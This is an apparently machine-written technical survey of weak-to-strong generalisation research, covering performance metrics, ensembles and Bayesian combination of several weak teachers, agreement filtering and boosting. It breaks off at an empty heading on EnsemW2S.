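# Repeated Training and Multiple Weak Supervisors in Weak-to-Strong Generalisation, and What They Cost

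## Training a strong model on the labels of one weak teacher

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a capable model trains on answers from a less capable one and becomes more accurate than the model that supplied them. Researchers study it mainly because they expect people to struggle to supervise future models. Developers steer today's language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad. Nobody can reliably judge a million lines of intricate code from a system more capable than any programmer, so people's labels for such a system will contain mistakes.

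In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI proposed studying the problem using only models. A small language model stands in for the human supervisor, and a much larger one for the system that humans cannot fully check. The simplest version uses one teacher and one round of training. Researchers have since added more teachers and more rounds. Both additions require more computation, and the simple version is the baseline they must outperform.

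### The three models

The experiment requires a task whose correct answers the researchers know. They take a small pretrained model (one already trained on a large body of text, but not for a particular task) and fine-tune it, or train it further, on correct labels for the task. The resulting model is the weak supervisor, or weak teacher. Its predictions on examples outside its training set are the weak labels, and some of them are wrong.

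A large pretrained model, the strong student, then trains on those weak labels. Finally, the researchers fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. That copy's score, called the strong ceiling, stands in for the best the large model could do on the task with perfect supervision. This last step is only for measurement, because people supervising a superhuman system would have no correct labels to train it on. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still sets out the same three steps.

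The experiments differ from human supervision in two ways that Burns and colleagues expected to make their results too optimistic. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, and so at reproducing people's mistakes, whereas a large model is less likely to have learned how small models err. Second, the pretraining text already contained human-level answers to tasks like those in the experiments. A superhuman model's training text may contain no superhuman answers, which could make its knowledge harder to draw out.

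### Two ways to score the student

The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 72% and the strong ceiling 80%. The student has closed 12 points of the 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 60%. PGR is 0% if the student only matches its supervisor and 100% if it matches the ceiling.

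PGR takes no account of how good the student was before anyone trained it. Say the large model already scored 68% untrained. Weak labels then added 4 points out of a possible 12. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, use a measure that starts from this point:

Recovery = (student − untrained student) / (strong ceiling − untrained student)

In the invented example, recovery is 33%. If the untrained model had scored 74%, training on weak labels would have made it worse and recovery would be −33%, but PGR would still be 60%.

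This happens with real models too. In one experiment by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, a model with one billion parameters from the open OLMo2 family taught one with 13 billion. Averaged over five multiple-choice benchmarks, the teacher scored 43.1%, the untrained student 73.8%, the student after training on weak labels 74.7%, and the strong ceiling 81.2%. Recovery is 12.2%. PGR calculated from the same scores is about 83%, but the untrained student would already have a PGR of about 81%, so training added only about two percentage points. Anyone comparing methods across papers has to check which of the two measures each paper reports.

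An alternative is to fine-tune the strong model directly on the small set of correct labels used to train the weak teacher. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) therefore adds an "outperforming ratio", which compares the student's error with that of this directly fine-tuned model. A ratio below 1 means that direct fine-tuning gives a better model with less computation.

### What one teacher and one round achieved

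In 2023, Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, which are now several generations old. The largest was pretrained with roughly ten million times as much computation as the smallest. The researchers called plain fine-tuning on weak labels the naive method. Their results differed a good deal between three kinds of task.

On 22 language benchmarks converted to yes-or-no questions, the naive method's PGR stayed above 20% even when a very weak teacher supervised a vastly larger student, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. PGR rose with the size of both the teacher and the student.

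On chess puzzles, by contrast, where the model has to name the best first move, PGR for any given teacher fell as the student grew. It could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest teachers. Some students of very weak teachers scored below the same model with no chess fine-tuning, so their PGR was negative. The decline in PGR with larger students is why the team then tried a chain of intermediate models on chess.

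Of the three tasks, the naive method did worst on reward modelling. A reward model predicts which of two responses a person would prefer, and developers use it to train assistants, so this task is the closest of the three to actual alignment work. The method usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the teacher was only a little smaller than the student. Burns and colleagues could not explain why reward models did so much worse than language benchmarks and listed this as an open question.

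Naive training sets a higher baseline with some more recent models. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that, with a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, it gave 71% to 87% recovery for five students of up to 14 billion parameters. The largest student scored 86.0% against a ceiling of 87.0%, which leaves only one point of room for improvement. In the OLMo2 family, however, recovery fell from 91% for a student of one billion parameters to 48% at seven billion and 12% at 13 billion. The model family can evidently affect recovery as much as the training method does.

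Reward models have also improved, at least on familiar data. In one comparison in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), the best student exceeded the strong ceiling by an average of 0.11 points when the test preferences came from the same source as its training data. On preferences from other sources, it scored 5.45 points below a model trained on correct labels from those sources. The weak teacher's errors don't account for all of that gap, because correct labels from one source also transfer imperfectly to others.

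### Why a student can beat its teacher

It is a little surprising that the student can outperform its teacher, because training pushes it to reproduce the teacher's answers. A student that reproduced them perfectly would have the teacher's accuracy and a PGR of zero.

Burns and colleagues favoured the explanation that the student already represents the task. A model that can write complicated code probably has some internal distinction between code that follows the instructions and code that does not. The weak labels then only have to indicate which distinction is relevant, and fairly sloppy labels can do that. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of this for small two-layer networks. Their student starts with a low-dimensional region that contains the right feature. Training on the teacher's outputs then finds the feature's direction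 within that region, and the number of examples needed depends on the dimension of the region rather than that of the whole input.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a case where the student learns a feature that the teacher cannot represent. In pictures of dogs, for example, the face might be easy to recognise and the tail hard. The teacher, a linear network, can use faces but does no better than chance on pictures that show only a tail. It labels pictures that show both correctly because of the face, and the student, a nonlinear network, can learn from them what tails look like. The student can then classify the tail-only pictures. The result depends on a large enough share of the pictures showing both features.

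Some of the teacher's errors are hard to copy. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, although the larger ones had more capacity to fit them. Most theoretical accounts attribute this to the student having more capacity, stronger regularisation (a penalty that keeps the fitted model simple), or training that stops early. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) adds a case with none of these advantages. Teacher and student are linear regressions of the same size, and the student trains to full convergence, but on a limited number of examples. That limit alone prevents the student from reproducing the teacher exactly.

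### Why it stops short

Students do copy their teacher's errors, though. If a student agreed with its teacher only where the teacher was right, their rate of agreement could never exceed the teacher's accuracy. Burns and colleagues measured agreement for naive students on all three tasks and found that it was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy.

The student also starts copying the teacher's mistakes early. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy on correct labels often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch (one pass through the training data). In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises examples it has seen many times, but here the student learns the pattern in the teacher's mistakes after seeing each example only once. When the team chose the best stopping point in hindsight, using the correct test labels, PGR rose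 by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and about 15 on the language tasks. Oh and colleagues observed the same pattern in their small networks with plentiful data. Test error fell almost to zero while the student still disagreed with many weak labels, but rose back close to the teacher's when training continued until the student fit every label.

How much the student improves on its teacher thus depends on how easily it can copy the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues tested the extreme case by including the weak label in every prompt, so that the student could copy it from there. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the unaltered tasks to 0.002. I would take this result seriously for human supervision, because language models are trained on so much human opinion, including mistakes, that they may copy human errors easily.

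### Random error and shared error

Students trained on equally accurate sets of weak labels can perform very differently. In a small experiment on science questions, Burns and colleagues trained students on two sets of labels with the same accuracy. One set came from a teacher that the student could imitate perfectly, and the other consisted of correct labels, some of which had been flipped at random. Students trained on the teacher's labels were barely more accurate than the teacher. Those trained on the randomly flipped labels were much more accurate than their labels, because random flips follow no pattern and largely cancel out over many examples.

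Patterned errors are not always more harmful than random ones. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) repeats the comparison on medical images, with weak labels from BiomedCLIP, a model that matches images to text. On two benchmarks, BiomedCLIP's errors lowered AUC (a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) by 0.08 to 0.20 more than random label flips at the same rate. On a third benchmark, of chest X-rays, its errors lowered AUC by 0.027 to 0.044 less than random flips did.

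With more than one teacher, it also matters whether the teachers make the same mistakes. If three teachers are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time when their errors are independent, but still only 70% when they all fail on the same questions. In this report, "random error" means mistakes that vary from one teacher to another, and "shared error" means systematic mistakes that teachers have in common. A student will readily learn a single teacher's systematic quirk, such as getting all the longest questions wrong, but a vote can remove the quirk if other teachers lack it.

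Shared error is the harder problem, because weak models tend to lack the same things. For example, averaging the outputs of any number of Oh and colleagues' linear teachers gives another linear network, so the average is still at chance on the tail-only pictures.

Theorists disagree somewhat about how firmly a teacher's systematic error limits its student. In the regression analysis of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a student can filter out much of its teacher's random variation, but what the teacher is structurally unable to capture still limits the student. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, find that a student can improve on its teacher even where systematic error dominates, and sometimes learns at the best possible rate from a teacher whose own error does not shrink with more data. The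 two analyses make different assumptions, and neither studies a language model. For linear students with squared loss, Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a supervisor's value depends on its errors after they have passed through the student's learning procedure, so the raw errors alone can be a misleading guide to that value.

The methods that go beyond one teacher and one round address different parts of this error. Ensembles, which combine several models' outputs into one label, target random error and leave most shared error in place. Boosting trains each new teacher with more weight on the examples earlier teachers got wrong. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses boosting to repair shortcomings that a plain vote would keep. This requires correct labels to identify the mistakes and a weak model able to learn the right answer. Choosing a teacher to suit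 the student targets the errors that this particular student would inherit. A chain of increasingly large models keeps each step small to try to limit the errors that arise when the gap between teacher and student is too large. Label refinement and repeated rounds let the strong model's own knowledge override the weak labels. This can correct errors that every weak teacher shares, but it may also reinforce the strong model's own errors.

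## Combining the labels of several weak models

The simplest way to use several weak models is to train them separately, have each one label the same examples, and merge their labels into one training set. Researchers merge the labels in four main ways.

In a majority vote, or hard voting, each teacher gives one answer and the most common answer becomes the label. In averaging, or soft voting, the label is the answer with the highest average probability across the teachers. The two methods can give different labels. Suppose three teachers put the probability that an answer is correct at 90%, 40% and 40%. The vote is two to one for "incorrect", but the average is about 57%, so averaging gives "correct". Averaging takes account of how confident each teacher is, which helps if teachers are right more often when they are more confident, but hurts if one of them is confidently wrong.

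A third way is to train the student on every teacher's label and add up the losses, with a weight for each teacher. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is linear in the label, so if the weights add up to one, this is the same as training on the weighted average of the labels. The two methods differ only when teachers write text, because there is no obvious way to average two differently worded sentences.

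Finally, an agreement filter keeps only the examples on which the teachers give the same answer. If two teachers are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and make errors independently, they agree on the right answer 49% of the time and on the wrong answer 9% of the time. About 84% of the labels in the filtered set are therefore correct, but the filter discards 42% of the examples.

### How correlated errors limit the benefit

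If three independent teachers are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. This is the chance that all three are right (0.7³, or 34.3%) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%). Five such teachers reach 83.7% and seven reach 87.4%. For voting to help, though, the teachers have to be better than chance. On yes-or-no questions, the majority vote of three independent teachers with 40% accuracy is right only 35.2% of the time.

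Real teachers' errors are correlated, and the effect is easiest to derive for an average. Let each of m teachers have an error with variance s², and let r be the correlation between any two teachers' errors, so that their covariance is r·s². The variance of the average is the sum of all m variances and all m(m − 1) covariances, divided by m²:

Variance of the average = [m·s² + m(m − 1)·r·s²] / m² = r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/m

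Adding teachers shrinks the second term but not the first. If r is 0, five teachers cut the variance to 0.2·s². If r is 0.6, they cut it only to 0.6·s² + 0.4·s²/5 = 0.68·s², which is about the variance that one and a half independent teachers would give. No number of teachers with that correlation could cut it below 0.6·s².

Correlation between teachers also makes a majority vote less accurate. Suppose five teachers, each 70% accurate, all give the same answer on 60% of questions and answer the rest independently. The correlation between any two is then 0.6, and the majority is right 75.5% of the time, compared with 83.7% if they answered every question independently.

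The formula covers only the variation of errors around their mean. If all the teachers also share a bias b, it adds b² to the expected squared error, however many teachers there are.

How similar are the errors of real language models? Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure for this. Simple agreement is misleading because accurate models agree a lot anyway. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on another 1%. An older measure, error consistency, subtracts this chance agreement:

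Error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here "agreement" means both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that choose different wrong answers count as agreeing, which overstates their similarity. Goel and colleagues' measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), has the same form but uses the models' full probabilities. Its observed agreement is the chance that both models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. A CAPA of 0 means two models agree only as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and a positive value means they share more mistakes than such models would.

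Among widely used models at the time, CAPA rose with capability, meaning that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Better teachers have smaller errors to begin with, but if r also rises, each teacher added to an ensemble removes a smaller share of the remaining error.

Goel and colleagues also compared weak teachers with their students, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. Students gained more from weak labels on tasks where they were less similar to their teacher. The researchers think this is because a dissimilar teacher has knowledge the student lacks. The result is a correlation, and each comparison involved only one teacher, so it doesn't directly show that a more varied group of teachers is better. However, it suggests that the teachers in a good group should differ from the student as well as from each other.

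The same study had nine models grade other models' free-text answers. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, including models from other families, and this remained true after the researchers controlled for the graded model's accuracy. If developers used several weak graders that all resembled the student, the graders would probably all overrate it, and averaging their grades would not correct this.

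### Several copies of one model

The easiest way to get extra teachers is to train the same pretrained model several times, but the copies are likely to make similar mistakes, so experimenters have to introduce some variety.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt that used bagging, which trains each copy of a model on a different random sample of the labelled data. The best version drew 10,000 examples with replacement from a pool of 10,000, so each copy trained on some examples more than once and missed others. The paper combined the copies by hard and soft voting. The models came from the GPT-2 family, which is now very old, and the task was SciQ, science exam questions converted to yes-or-no form.

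An ensemble generally needed more than five copies to beat a single model, and accuracy levelled off after about ten. This pattern is expected when the teachers are correlated. The team then trained students on labels from 17 copies of the smallest GPT-2, and separately on labels from seven copies of the next size up.

| Source of the labels | Label accuracy | GPT-2 medium student | GPT-2 large student | GPT-2 XL student |
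|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-2 small | 66.1% | 65.9% | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| 17 copies of GPT-2 small | 68.9% | 67.8% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| One GPT-2 medium | 69.4% | – | 71.7% | 73.0% |
| Seven copies of GPT-2 medium | 71.4% | – | 72.7% | 73.8% |

Bagging improved the labels by 2 to 3 points but the students by less, and the largest student supervised by GPT-2 small gained nothing. With only 2,000 test examples, each score has a standard error of about one point, so even the gains in the table are uncertain.

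The students of GPT-2 small were also no longer more accurate than their labels. The XL student was 2.1 points more accurate than the single teacher but 0.7 points less accurate than the ensemble. Sang and colleagues suggested that the gap between teacher and student was too wide for better labels to matter much. Another possibility, which they did not test, is that the student would have corrected some of the random errors anyway, so removing them beforehand helped less.

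A different ensemble supports the idea that label accuracy is a poor guide to student accuracy, though the differences are small enough to be noise. It combined classifiers built on 13 different layers of GPT-2 medium. Its labels were slightly more accurate than bagging's (71.9% against 71.4%), but its students were slightly less accurate, at 72.1% and 73.1%. Sang and colleagues thought that bagging might have kept the teachers more varied.

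A later experiment more clearly separates the number of teachers from their variety. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) uses the strong model to help its weak teachers. For each question, two instances of Qwen-14B argued for opposite answers over three turns. The weak model, Qwen-7B, then trained on correct labels with the transcript attached to each question. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, so the weak model can get reliable information from a strong model that could not otherwise be trusted. Four such weak models labelled new examples, and the student trained on the average of their predictions.

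Lang and colleagues tried two sorts of ensemble. In one, all four weak models read the same debate and differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. In the other, each model read a separately generated debate. These are the students' accuracies, with PGR in brackets:

| Task | One teacher, with debate | Four teachers, same debate | Four teachers, different debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 91.7% (50.0%) | 91.8% (52.9%) | 92.6% (76.5%) |
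| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 88.2% (56.4%) | 88.3% (59.0%) | 88.7% (69.2%) |
| CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | 88.4% (39.1%) | 88.4% (39.1%) | 88.8% (56.5%) |
| AnthropicHH (human preferences) | 49.5% (35.0%) | 49.7% (45.0%) | 50.2% (70.0%) |

Adding three teachers that were given the same debate as the first raised the score by at most 0.2 points. An ensemble whose teachers were given different debates scored 0.4 to 0.9 points higher than a single teacher. We would expect this if models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed make nearly the same errors. On the two tasks where the team varied the size of the ensemble, ensembles of four did clearly better than ensembles of three, but a fifth and sixth member added little.

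The PGR figures look much more impressive than the accuracies because the gap between the naively trained teacher and the strong ceiling was only 2.0 to 3.9 points. On AnthropicHH, the teacher scored 48.8% and the ceiling 50.8%, both about what guessing would give if the two answers were equally common, so a PGR of 70% there means very little. The improvement from varied teachers is more believable on the other three tasks, though still under a point.

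Debate alone also helped little. With a single teacher, it improved the student by 0.2 points over ordinary weak labels on three tasks and not at all on the fourth. Most of the benefit came from combining teachers that had read different arguments. Lang and colleagues suggest that one small model cannot make full use of a long transcript, so several models reading different transcripts extract more together.

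### Different models, and a distribution over their labels

Using different pretrained models is another way to get varied errors. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, used five small models from different developers, each with 0.8 to 1.4 billion parameters: GPT2-Large, OPT-1.3B, Pythia-1.4B, BLOOM-1B1 and TinyLlama. They used Qwen-7B as the student for classification.

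Their baseline, the naive multi-teacher loss, is the weighted sum described above:

Naive loss = Σᵢ λᵢ · CE(student's prediction, teacher i's label)

CE is cross-entropy and λᵢ is the weight on teacher i. In the classification experiments all the weights were equal.

One drawback of this loss is that it treats a handful of teachers as if they were the whole population. Cui and colleagues think of each teacher as one person drawn from a much larger group with varying opinions. A three-to-two split among five people is weaker evidence about that group than a 300-to-200 split among 500, but the average label is 60% in both cases. The Bayesian method is meant to represent this difference.

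The student outputs a positive number αₖ for each possible answer k instead of a single set of probabilities. These numbers behave roughly like counts of evidence and define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. With two possible answers, α values of 3 and 2 give the first answer a mean probability of 60%, as do values of 300 and 200, but the second pair represents much more certainty that the true probability is close to 60%.

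The training loss has two parts. The first rewards the student for giving the teachers' labels a high probability. For a label k it equals

log α₀ − log αₖ

where α₀ is the sum of all the α values. The second part penalises evidence for answers other than the label by pulling their α values towards 1, which represents having no evidence. The method computes this loss for every possible answer, weights it by the probability that each teacher gave to the answer, and then sums over teachers. If the teachers all agree, evidence for their answer mostly escapes the penalty. If they are split, each answer counts as wrong for some of them, and the penalty pushes all the α values down.

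Since αₖ/α₀ is the student's mean prediction for answer k, log α₀ − log αₖ is the cross-entropy of that prediction. Weighting these terms by the teachers' probabilities and summing over the answers gives the naive loss, so the first part of the Bayesian loss is the same as the naive loss. In classification, any advantage of the Bayesian method therefore has to come from the penalty and how it interacts with the rest of training.

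The rest of training includes an optional auxiliary confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues introduced. It adds a second target, namely the student's own current best answer, and gradually gives that target more weight. The student can then hold on to its own answer where it disagrees with the weak labels. Without this loss, the Bayesian method did no better than the naive one on SciQ. The strong ceiling was 89.8%, and the students scored as follows, averaged over three runs:

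| Source of the labels | Without auxiliary loss | With auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best single teacher | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Three teachers, naive loss | 81.6% | 83.1% |
| Three teachers, Bayesian | 81.9% | 85.0% |
| Five teachers, naive loss | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| Five teachers, Bayesian | 83.1% | 86.6% |

Without the auxiliary loss, five teachers were no better than TinyLlama alone. With it, the Bayesian student scored 1.3 points above the one trained with the naive loss and 2.3 points above the student of the best single teacher. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the student's own answers entering the estimated distribution alongside the teachers'. The runs varied by about half a point, so the lead over the naive loss is probably real, though small.

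The best single teacher is a hard baseline to beat, because choosing it requires knowing which teacher is best. With the auxiliary loss, the five students with one teacher each averaged 82.9%, and the worst, taught by Pythia, reached only 79.3%. An ensemble avoids the risk of choosing the worst teacher.

Cui and colleagues calculated their headline PGR of 82.8% for five teachers by measuring PGR against each teacher separately and averaging the results. Any improvement from merging the labels therefore counts as performance recovered by the student, even if the merged labels were already much better than any single teacher's.

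The advantage was larger on CosmosQA, where the three teachers were only 64% to 65% accurate and the ceiling was 84.7%. With the auxiliary loss, the Bayesian student scored 76.0%, against 73.1% for the best student trained on one teacher's labels. Neither the naive loss nor FlyingSquid beat that single-teacher result. FlyingSquid is an older method that estimates each labeller's accuracy from patterns of agreement.

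The SciQ teachers agreed with one another on about 75% of test questions, which Cui and colleagues took as a sign that the teachers complement each other well. But independent teachers with the same average accuracy, 71%, would agree on only 59%. Error consistency is therefore about 0.39, and for two equally accurate teachers on yes-or-no questions this equals the correlation r between their errors. With r = 0.39, the variance formula gives 0.51·s² for five teachers, about the same as for two independent teachers. So five models from five developers were better than five copies of one model probably would have been, but much worse than five independent teachers would have been.

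### When the teachers write text

Merging labels is harder when each label is a piece of text. Cui and colleagues tested this on slot filling, in which a model reads a request to a home assistant and extracts details such as the time of a meeting. The student was Llama-2-7B. Scores are given from 0 to 100 and use a form of F1 that gives partial credit for near matches.

The student needs to know how sure each teacher was of what it wrote, but the models split words into tokens (the units of text they process) differently. The method uses whole words as a bridge:

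1. It multiplies a teacher's probabilities for the tokens in a word to get a probability for the whole word.
2. It divides the word's probability among the student's own tokens, giving higher probabilities to tokens where the student is more confident.
3. It spreads the remaining probability over all other tokens in proportion to the student's current predictions.

This conversion mattered more than the choice of loss. The Bayesian student with five teachers scored 65.6 when it treated every teacher's text as certain. Adding the probabilities of the written tokens raised this to 70.4, and spreading the remaining probability over other tokens raised it to 72.1. The best score with the naive loss was 71.6, about half a point lower, a difference well within the variation between runs. The best student of one teacher scored 70.2, and the strong ceiling was 74.8.

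Cui and colleagues also tried joint decoding, in which each teacher proposes five answers, all the teachers score all the proposals, and the highest-scoring one becomes the label. The method reached 70.3 with three teachers but only 67.1 with five. TinyLlama's scoring caused the drop, since the result recovered to 70.6 when TinyLlama could propose answers but not score them. One poor scorer can therefore harm a method that picks a single answer, whereas the weighted losses still improved slightly with five teachers.

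In this experiment, unequal weights partly protected those losses from bad teachers. Cui and colleagues based the weights on the models' performance, giving OPT and BLOOM 0.3 each, Pythia 0.2, and GPT2-Large and TinyLlama 0.1 each. With equal weights, the Bayesian student's score fell from 72.1 to 71.5, and with weights set by each teacher's confidence on each example, it fell to 68.7. Choosing weights by performance requires some correct labels, which plain averaging does not need.

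After this training, the student generated several answers to each request and the teachers scored them. The student then trained to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest, using a version of direct preference optimisation. That method trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and this version allows for some pairs being the wrong way round. This raised the average score from 72.1 to 72.4.

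### Keeping only the labels on which teachers agree

Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested an agreement filter with two teachers on their five multiple-choice benchmarks. Every method trained on the same number of examples, so the filter did not leave the student with less data. Recovery, which starts from the untrained student's score, changed as follows:

| Student | Unfiltered labels | Labels on which two teachers agree |
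|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 90.8% | 93.8% |
| OLMo2-7B | 48.3% | 66.7% |
| OLMo2-13B | 12.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.0% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.3% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.8% | 75.0% |

The two larger OLMo2 students gained 1.6 and 2.0 points of accuracy, while the three larger Qwen3 students lost 0.9 to 1.3. Most of the change came from a few benchmarks. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student rose from 54.2% to 61.8% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. It had scored 65.4% before any training, so the filter recovered only part of the accuracy lost to weak labels. The Qwen3 losses were largest on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, where the 8-billion-parameter student fell from 84.3% to 81.0%. None of the three Qwen3 students lost accuracy on the easier ARC-Easy.

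It is unclear why the same filter helped one family and hurt the larger members of the other. The most natural explanation is that two weak teachers mostly agree on easy questions, so filtering leaves few of the hard questions from which a strong student can still learn. The large losses on ARC-Challenge fit this explanation.

A separate chess experiment gives it some indirect support. Uzunoğlu and colleagues drew random puzzles with the same mix of difficulty as those chosen by their learned filter, which favoured easier puzzles. Compared with ordinary random sampling, this easier mix improved the Qwen3 students with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters but lowered the 8-billion student's score from 33.7% to 32.7% and the 14-billion student's from 38.1% to 35.9%. The experiment didn't test the agreement filter, though, and the 4-billion student improved with easier chess puzzles but did worse with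 agreement filtering.

Shared errors may also be part of the explanation. In the earlier example of two teachers with 70% accuracy, filtering raised label accuracy to 84% when their errors were independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, filtering raises it to only 74%. The wrong labels that remain are those on which both teachers make the same mistake, and a student may find such mistakes easier to learn than scattered ones. A poor second teacher would make filtering even less effective, since its agreement would be weak evidence that a label is right.

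The families also differed in how well their larger students learned from unfiltered labels. The larger OLMo2 students did badly, so removing errors could help them a lot. The larger Qwen3 students already recovered more than 75% without a filter, and for them the loss of useful examples may have outweighed the benefit of cleaner labels.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues got better results with a single teacher than with agreement between two. They put five worked examples in the teacher's prompt and kept the answers to which it gave the highest probability. Recovery was higher for all eight students, including 93.4% against 75.0% for Qwen3-14B.

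## Training weak models one after another to correct each other

Boosting trains the weak models one after another, focusing each new one on what the earlier ones got wrong. It targets the mistakes that a vote or an average would keep. This requires correct labels, which are available for the questions the weak models already train on in weak-to-strong experiments. The hope is that a group that has corrected its mistakes on those questions will also make fewer mistakes on the questions it labels for the student.

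### AdaBoost for yes-or-no labels

The best-known boosting method is AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in 1995. A Princeton course handout, *The training error theorem for boosting*, sets out these steps for N labelled examples:

1. Give every example the same weight, 1/N.
2. Train a weak model on the weighted examples. Its weighted error, e, is the total weight of the examples it gets wrong.
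3. Give the model a voting weight α = ½ ln((1 − e)/e). This is zero for a model at chance (e = 0.5) and grows as the error shrinks.
4. Multiply the weight of each example the model got wrong by exp(α) and the weight of each example it got right by exp(−α). Then rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new weights. After the last round, all the models vote, each with its own voting weight.

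Suppose there are ten examples and the first model gets three wrong. Its weighted error is 0.3 and its voting weight is 0.42. The weight of each example it got wrong rises from 0.100 to 0.167, and the weight of each one it got right falls to 0.071. The three it got wrong now carry half the total weight, so the first model would score 50% on the reweighted data. This happens whatever the model's error was. The second model can therefore beat chance only if it has learned something the first did not.

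Lecture slides by Zhang, *Boosting*, show that if every model's weighted error is at most ½ − γ, where γ is the model's edge over chance, the final vote's error on the training examples is at most exp(−2Tγ²) after T models. For models that are right on 60% of the weighted examples, γ is 0.1, and the bound is 90% after five models, 13.5% after 100 and below 0.01% after 500. The number of models needed to reach a given error grows with 1/γ², as *Escaping Collapse* (2025) notes when comparing boosting with its own method of training language models on weak data. Halving the edge therefore quadruples the number of models. Training that many is practical with the very simple classifiers that people usually boost, but not with language models.

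AdaBoost also has trouble with wrong labels. A mislabelled example looks the same as a hard one, so it can gain weight round after round. Agrawal and colleagues mention this weakness and avoid it in their experiments by boosting on correct labels, but labels from people would contain some mistakes.

### An early attempt with GPT-2

Sang and colleagues tried boosting in 2024 alongside the bagging experiments described above, with copies of GPT-2 small and yes-or-no science questions. They used AdaBoost and gradient boosting, which sets the example weights to reduce the combined loss of the models trained so far. Each new model was less accurate than the last. The first three AdaBoost models scored 68.5%, 63.8% and 52.0%. With gradient boosting, accuracy fell from 69.2% for the first model to 54.2% for the fifth.

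Some decline is expected, because later models train mainly on hard examples but are tested on an ordinary mix. But the later AdaBoost models' training loss also fell little, so they had not learned much about the hard examples either. Combining three models raised label accuracy only slightly, from 68.5% to 68.6% with AdaBoost and to 69.5% with gradient boosting. The GPT-2 large student gained 0.8 points with gradient boosting, while the larger GPT-2 XL student lost 0.6 points with gradient boosting and 0.9 with AdaBoost. With 2,000 test examples, none of these changes is clearly different from zero. Sang and colleagues concluded that the hard examples were too unlike the rest of the data to teach the models anything general.

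Agrawal and colleagues later had much more success with AdaBoost on the same task. They report average accuracy improvements of 6.5% when they split the data at random and 3% when the weak models trained on easy questions and the student on hard ones. With GPT-2 medium as the teacher and GPT-2 large as the student, the student beat the strong ceiling on the random split. It is unclear why the results differ so much from the earlier ones. Like the earlier work, though, Agrawal and colleagues found a case where boosting improved the teacher but not its students, which was GPT-2 small on the easy-to-hard split.

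### Why generated text is harder

AdaBoost gives a negative voting weight to any model that is wrong more than half the time. On yes-or-no questions, such a model is worse than a coin toss. But a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, so it can be wrong more than half the time and still be far more accurate than random guessing.

SAMME, an extension of AdaBoost to K labels, deals with this by adding log(K − 1) to the voting weight. The weight is then positive for any model that beats random guessing, which has an accuracy of 1/K. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, though, the added term is 10.8. A model with a weighted error of 0.4 gets a weight of 11.2 and one with an error of 0.5 gets 10.8, so the more accurate model's vote counts only slightly more.

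Beating random guessing is also too weak a requirement when there are more than two labels. Mukherjee and Schapire (2011) prove in *A Theory of Multiclass Boosting* that models can then meet SAMME's requirement even though no boosting algorithm can guarantee that combining them will reduce training error. For example, a model might always narrow ten labels down to the right label and one wrong one, then pick between them at random. It would be right 50% of the time, five times the rate of guessing, but a vote among many such models would still not settle which of the two is right. Cho and Libgober (2021) restore the guarantee in *Iterative Weak Learnability and Multi-Class AdaBoost* by requiring models to beat chance within every subset of two or more labels.

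Generating text creates two further difficulties. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake can spoil the rest of the answer. Different models also write answers of different lengths, so there is no obvious way to line up their tokens for a vote.

### EnsemW2S, step by step

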